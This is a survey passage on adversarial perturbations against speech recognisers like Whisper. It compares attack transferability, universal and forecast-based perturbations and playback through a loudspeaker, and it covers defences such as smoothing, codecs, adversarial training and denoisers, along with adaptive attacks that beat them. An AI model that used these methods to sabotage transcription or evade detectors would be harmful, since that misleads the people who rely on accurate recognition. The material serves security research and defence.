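Recognition degraded most for the languages with the least data in Whisper's training set. When a language has plenty of training data, the decoder may recognise its words well enough despite a wrong language token. For Armenian and Lithuanian, the outputs were mostly a nonsensical mix of the true language and the one the attack targeted. Some errors may be spelling differences, since a Lithuanian word written by Serbian conventions counts as wrong even if it sounds right.

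Serbian was the most damaging target language for most source languages, but not for Danish or Indonesian, and Olivier and Raj found no clear rule. Steering English speech towards English had no effect on WER, which suggests that the damage in the other cases came from the change of language, not from the added signal.

The attack works only when the software has to detect the language. English-only models don't perform this step, and users of a multilingual model can avoid the attack by setting the language themselves.

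## Whether the damage carries over to other models and survives defences

Most of the error rates so far come from white-box tests, in which the attacker has the recogniser's weights. An attacker without them has to substitute a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, for the word error rate (WER), and a surrogate model with public weights for the hidden recogniser. Either substitution can fail. The loss can rise on the surrogate model without causing errors there, and a perturbation that ruins the surrogate model's transcripts can leave the hidden model's transcripts intact. Researchers call a perturbation transferable if it also works on models that weren't used to compute it.

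### Why a perturbation may not transfer

For a small perturbation, the hidden model's loss changes by about Σᵢ *h*ᵢδᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is that model's derivative for sample *i*. The attacker can't compute *h*ᵢ, so each step follows the sign of the surrogate model's derivative instead. Suppose the two derivatives have the same sign for a share *q* of the samples, regardless of their size. A perturbation at the amplitude limit ε then raises the hidden model's loss by about

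ε · (2*q* − 1) · Σᵢ|*h*ᵢ|.

The perturbation has no systematic effect if the signs agree half the time, but at 55% agreement it has a tenth of the effect of a white-box attack. For the two-second recording considered earlier, that is still about 14 times the effect of random noise, so even slight agreement between two models is useful to an attacker.

Models probably agree more if they have similar designs, training data and input features. Agreement can also fall during an attack. After the first few steps, the attacker computes gradients at points chosen to suit the surrogate model, and the perturbation becomes increasingly specific to that model, as Dong and colleagues found with images.

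*Hearing the Unspoken* cites earlier evidence that targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers. Untargeted attacks are more likely to transfer because they succeed if the hidden model produces any wrong transcript.

### Transfer between Whisper and Speech2Text

In their 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues computed perturbations on two Whisper models and three Speech2Text (S2T) models, then tested each perturbation on the other four. On LibriSpeech at a nominal 30 dB, projected gradient descent (PGD) on Whisper-tiny gave that model a WER of 92.3%. The same altered recordings gave Whisper-base a WER of 43.8% and S2T-large only 13.6%. The table lists these and other pairs, with the two momentum methods and SAGO, the method that perturbs only speech:

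| Surrogate model → tested model | Clean WER | PGD | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny → Whisper-base | 4.5% | 43.8% | 56.0% | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| Whisper-tiny → S2T-large | 3.1% | 13.6% | 18.3% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| S2T-medium → S2T-small | 3.7% | 39.5% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 65.9% |
| S2T-medium → S2T-large | 3.1% | 24.0% | 30.4% | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| S2T-medium → Whisper-base | 4.5% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 12.0% | 24.4% |

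Perturbations transfer much better within a model family than between families, even though Whisper and S2T are both encoder-decoder models. Transfer also depends on which model the perturbations were made on. Those made with PGD on S2T-large gave S2T-small a WER of 49.7%, while those made on S2T-small gave S2T-large a WER of only 17.1%. The smaller model may be easier to damage.

An attack's white-box strength does not reliably predict how well it transfers. On the surrogate model, S2T-medium, PGD reached a WER of 100% and SAGO 88.9%, but SAGO's perturbations did far more damage to the other four models.

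However, SAGO's advantage depends heavily on the recordings. When attacks made on S2T-medium were tested on S2T-small, SAGO led PGD by 26 points on LibriSpeech but by six on LJ-Speech, and at 35 dB on LJ-Speech the two methods performed equally well. Gao and colleagues credit SAGO's results on S2T to its focus on speech, but that doesn't explain why the benefit varies so much between two collections of read English.

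### Changing features that many models share

Some researchers have tried to make perturbations less specific by working with representations of sound instead of a single recogniser's output. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, use WavLM, a network trained to represent speech for many purposes. They take a recording of somebody speaking a chosen target sentence and add this term to an ordinary targeted loss:

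L = 1 − cos(*E*(*x* + δ), *E*(*x*ₜ)).

*E* gives the output of one WavLM layer, *x*ₜ is the target recording, and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Lowering L makes the altered audio resemble the target recording in WavLM's representation. The surrogate model was DeepSpeech 2, a CTC recogniser. For the hidden models, Jin and colleagues counted any transcription errors, whether or not the target sentence appeared.

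They added the term to three earlier attacks and tested 200 LibriSpeech recordings on Whisper-large-v3:

| Attack | WER without the term | WER with the term | SNR without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 51.4% | 77.1% | 8.84 → 8.83 dB |
| Y&S | 59.7% | 78.0% | 7.62 → 8.06 dB |
| FAAG | 31.4% | 63.6% | 15.00 → 13.07 dB |

FAAG had the largest gain, but its perturbation was also about 25% larger in amplitude, and an automatic estimate of sound quality fell from 2.71 to 1.92 on a five-point scale. The other two gains came at nearly the same SNR, so they are better evidence for the new loss. With C&W, WER on DeepSpeech 2 itself stayed at about 110%, so the extra damage to other models came from better transfer.

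All of these perturbations are loud. At 9 dB, the added signal has more than a third of the speech's amplitude, compared with about a thirtieth at 30 dB. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the errors, since Olivier and Raj measured a WER of 32.6% for an earlier Whisper-large under white noise as strong as the speech. But Jin and colleagues' results provide little evidence about perturbations that a listener might miss.

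They also found that WavLM's lower layers helped most and that the benefit shrank with depth. They suggest that the lower layers describe basic sound patterns, which differ less between recognisers than the later, more abstract representations.

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) adds the perturbation directly to the features that WavLM extracts from the recording. A vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, then turns the result back into audio. The perturbation's norm may be at most a tenth of the features' norm. The loss is still the cross-entropy of the correct transcript, computed on Whisper-small, with penalties for abrupt changes and unusual high-frequency sound.

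On Whisper-small, the attack reached a WER of 75.4%, slightly below MI-FGSM's 77.7%. On models the attacker hadn't used, its WER was on average 26.6 points higher than that of the strongest earlier method. It reached 53.0% on Whisper-large, 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0. The last two are CTC models, so the damage carried over to a different type of recogniser. Part of the attack's success on them may come from WavLM, which belongs to the same broad class of speech networks.

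The researchers required every attack to score at least 2.5 on three automatic measures of speech quality, but didn't compare the attacks at equal SNR. The vocoder rebuilds the whole recording, so this attack makes a different kind of change from the ordinary attacks, though not necessarily a smaller one. The ordinary attacks used an amplitude limit of 0.02, ten times Gao and colleagues' limit for 35 dB, and scored lower for quality than the rebuilt speech. Ten volunteers judged 86% of pairs of original and altered clips indistinguishable, and their transcripts of the altered clips had a WER of 5.5%.

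### Forecasting the next words

To disrupt recognition of live speech, an attacker has to compute the perturbation before the speaker says the words it will cover. *Hearing the Unspoken*, also from June 2026, transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech and uses Llama 3 8B to predict how the sentence continues. A separate network, trained to raise the CTC loss of wav2vec 2.0, then uses the audio and the text to produce a three-second perturbation 20 dB below the speech, or a tenth of its amplitude. WER on clean speech was about 2%.

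With one second of speech to listen to, the results depended strongly on the delay before the perturbation began:

| Delay | Audio and forecast | Audio only | One shared perturbation | PGD with the whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.5 s | 16.3% | 19.6% | 14.9% | 15.6% |
| 1.0 s | 18.9% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 14.6% |

The 35.6% WER in the paper's abstract applies only with no delay, but the software takes 0.6 seconds on average to produce a perturbation. At realistic delays, WER was below 20%, and the forecast didn't always help. It helped more consistently after two seconds of listening. WER was then 19% to 20% at the two longer delays, compared with 13% to 14% for audio alone.

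The PGD figures look too low. An attacker who has the whole recording could use the same perturbation that was made from the forecast, so the best attack with full knowledge must be at least as strong. PGD must have failed to find the best perturbation, or raised the CTC loss without a matching rise in WER. The forecast's role is also unclear. When the researchers replaced it with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words, the 35.6% fell to 23.5%, so correct guesses can't fully explain the result.

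Without retraining, the perturbations gave HuBERT a WER of up to 19%. Whisper-small's WER stayed within about 1.5 points of its clean value of 4%. *Hearing the Unspoken* offers three possible reasons why Whisper was less affected. Its decoder can use context to repair damaged words, its training set is large and labelled, and it works from log-mel features while the CTC models take raw audio. The experiment changes all three at once, so it can't separate their effects.

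### One perturbation for many recordings

Instead of predicting the speech, an attacker can look for one perturbation that works whatever the speaker says. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, trace untargeted perturbations of this kind to Neekhara and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*. The attacker maximises the average loss over a set of training recordings,

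(1/*n*) Σⱼ J(*x*ⱼ + δ, *y*ⱼ),

and hopes that the result also works on new ones. The gradient is now an average too. Where one recording's derivative is positive and another's is negative, they partly cancel, so a shared perturbation usually has to be louder than one fitted to a single recording.

Cancellation should be less of a problem if all the recordings have the same target. The clip that mutes Whisper uses the end token as its shared target. Olivier and Raj used a language token, training a single 30-second signal to make Whisper-medium detect Serbian. They trained it on 70 sentences, ten in each of seven languages, and tested it on others. At almost 40 dB, it raised WER by 20 to 40 points in every language, which was less than their attacks fitted to each recording did.

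Sun and colleagues wanted any wrong transcript, but they chose a fixed target sentence because they found that a target keeps the gradients more consistent. They built the perturbation from 500 LibriSpeech recordings on Whisper-small and also trained it to make speaker-recognition software identify a chosen person. They counted a transcript as ruined if its character error rate was at least 50%. The perturbation ruined every test transcript from Whisper-small and DeepSpeech 2, and 60% to 84% of those from three commercial services.

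The perturbation had more than twice the amplitude of the speech (an SNR of −7 dB). The loss included a masking term meant to hide the added sound, but removing this term changed the SNR by less than 0.1 dB and left the estimated quality at 1.6 out of 5. Olivier and Raj measured a WER of 52% for Whisper-small under white noise at 0 dB, which is considerably quieter than the perturbation. Without a test of random noise at −7 dB, it is impossible to tell how much of the damage required an optimised signal.

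### Playing perturbations through the air

Olivier and Raj state that their attacks can't work on live speech. Most need time to compute a perturbation for each recording, and all of them alter a digital file. If a loudspeaker plays the perturbation while a person talks, distortion from the room matters, and so does the perturbation's timing relative to the speech. At 16,000 samples a second, a 4,000 Hz tone repeats every four samples, so a shift of two samples reverses its sign. Sound travels about 4 cm in that time, so a small movement of the loudspeaker or microphone can reverse the sign of the high-frequency part of a perturbation.

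Playing a finished recording avoids the timing problem, because the speech and perturbation leave the loudspeaker together. Echoes still defeated most of the targeted examples in Ettenhofer and colleagues' office, but the attack that rebuilds speech with a vocoder did much better. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a WER of 78.2% for 100 attacked sentences played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones, compared with 7.5% for clean recordings treated the same way.

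This was a preliminary test with three speakers, a fixed volume and phones facing the loudspeaker. It didn't include an ordinary perturbation for comparison, so it doesn't establish that rebuilt speech survives playback better. It also didn't test interference with a live voice, since the attacker needs the original recording first. *Hearing the Unspoken* addresses live speech, but its experiments are all digital.

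### Defences and their cost on clean speech

A defence has to reduce the damage without making ordinary transcription less accurate. The next table compares results from Olivier and Raj, Prescott and colleagues, *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, and Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*. The attacks differ, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

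| Defence | Recogniser | Clean WER | WER under attack | Did the attack allow for the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Whisper-base | 3.4% → 9.6% | 90.3% → 35.6% | Not stated |
| Neural codec (Mimi) | Whisper-base | 5.3% → value not printed | 38.5% → 8.9% | No |
| Adversarial training | Whisper-small | 4.8% → 5.7% | 61.1% → 8.7% | No |
| Adversarially trained denoiser | Conformer hybrid | 4.5% → 5.7% | 97.8% → 25.4% | Yes |

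Randomised smoothing adds random noise to every recording before the model transcribes it. The noise in the table has a standard deviation of 0.02. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, that is about eleven times as strong as a perturbation at 35 dB, so it can disrupt the perturbation's precise pattern. This defence suits Whisper because the model copes well with random noise. Raising the standard deviation to 0.03 increased WER to 18.9% on clean speech and 37.6% under attack.

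Whether smoothing is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share *p* of recordings carries the 35 dB perturbation, the average WER in percent is 3.4 + 86.9*p* without smoothing and 9.6 + 26.0*p* with it. The two are equal when *p* is about 10%, and below that smoothing causes more errors than it prevents.

A neural codec compresses speech by matching its features to entries in learned lists, called codebooks, and rebuilds the sound from those entries. Detail that fits no entry is lost, including part of the perturbation. In their March 2026 experiments, Prescott and colleagues applied codecs to recordings attacked with an amplitude limit of 0.001. Three neural codecs reduced Whisper-base's WER to between 8.9% and 11.1%, while the older formats MP3 and Opus left it at about 19%. MP3 and Opus raised wav2vec 2.0's WER from 10% to about 17%, because the compression did more harm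 than the attack.

Prescott and colleagues plot the effect of the neural codecs on clean speech but do not give the values. In another of their tests, Whisper's WER was only about 7% on attacked speech passed through the same codecs, so the codecs probably add less than two points to the WER on clean speech.

Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself. The developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to transcribe the altered recordings correctly, which amounts to solving

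min over θ of the average of [max over δ of J(*x* + δ, *y*; θ)],

where θ stands for the model's weights. The surrogate loss appears on both sides, since the attack raises it and the training lowers it. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, four versions of this training each cost Whisper-small about one point of WER on clean speech. They cut WER under PGD to between 8% and 10%, but VMI-FGSM still reached 30% to 39%.

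The vocoder attack kept WER at 67% to 71% against all four. Training on small additive perturbations evidently gave little protection against speech rebuilt by a vocoder. Of three defences that process the audio before transcription, two did no better, and the third left WER at 57%.

In March 2026, Pizarro and colleagues proposed a defence that needs much less computation. Their software picks at random among three number formats each time it runs the model. The formats round intermediate results differently, so a finely tuned perturbation may stop working when the format changes. On clean audio, Whisper's WER stayed at about 2%. The largest increase was for an older recurrent model, whose WER rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

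They tested only targeted attacks and measured WER against the attacker's sentence, so a higher figure means a better defence. This WER rose from zero to 47% for a Whisper model trained in 32-bit precision, but reached only 11% for the corresponding CTC model, so most of the attacker's words still came through. Neither figure shows whether the model recovered the correct words. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* has some results for untargeted attacks, using a voting version of the method that it doesn't define. WER fell from 61% to 46% under PGD, but only from 78% to 76% under MI-FGSM.

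### Attackers who know the defence

The WER measured under one attack is only a lower bound on the damage that a perturbation of the same size could do. It may be far below the true worst case if the attacker computed the perturbation on the undefended model. The undefended model then serves as a surrogate for the defended one, and the test measures transfer. A low WER in such a test could mean either that the defence eliminated harmful perturbations or that the attack failed to find them. An attacker who learns of the defence can include it when computing the perturbation, so a fair test must include it too.

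Joshi and colleagues tested a denoiser, a network trained to remove perturbations, in front of a recogniser that combines a neural network with an older kind of decoder. Under a seven-step attack that took the denoiser into account, with an amplitude limit of 0.01, WER was 41%, compared with 64% without a defence. With 500 steps, WER rose to 94%, almost as high as under the same attack without the denoiser, which suggests that the denoiser had looked useful because the seven-step attack was weak.

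Their best defence trained the denoiser against attacks on the whole system and left the recogniser unchanged. With this defence, WER under the 500-step attack was 25.4%. The attacker knew the defence, so this result is stronger evidence than the lower figures for Whisper-small. However, it comes from 100 recordings and from attacks aimed at a target sentence, and an untargeted attack might cause more errors. The defence also failed against larger perturbations, with a WER of 83% at a limit of 0.1, which is easy to hear.

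An attacker who knows about a defence still needs a useful gradient through it. A neural codec chooses the nearest entry in each codebook, so a small change to the audio usually leaves the choice the same, and the gradient is zero for the same reason as with WER. Prescott and colleagues first tried a standard workaround that treats the codec as if it left the audio unchanged. At an amplitude limit of 0.005, Whisper's WER was about 7%, lower than under the uninformed attack at a fifth of that limit. An attack with more knowledge and a larger limit should do more damage, so this result suggested that the optimisation had failed rather than that the defence was strong.

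They then used a smoother approximation of the codec to compute the perturbation, and the real codec for the final test. The loss rose much further, and WER was substantially higher. An intermediate number of codebooks had seemed best against the uninformed attack, because using few damages the speech and using many preserves the perturbation. That advantage largely disappeared against the better-informed attack, so the first test was a poor basis for choosing the number of codebooks.

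Random number formats were no better as a defence. When Pizarro and colleagues optimised perturbations for all three formats together, every attack produced the exact target sentence. Their detector, which used disagreement between the formats to identify altered recordings, did no better than chance against these attacks.

A defence that an informed attacker can beat may still force the attacker to add more noise. When Pizarro and colleagues combined their detector with one that measures the model's uncertainty, attacks on three German CTC models still escaped reliable detection, but only with much larger perturbations. Against the stronger combination, segmental SNR fell from 17–19 dB to between −1 and 4 dB, a level at which a listener would easily hear the added noise.
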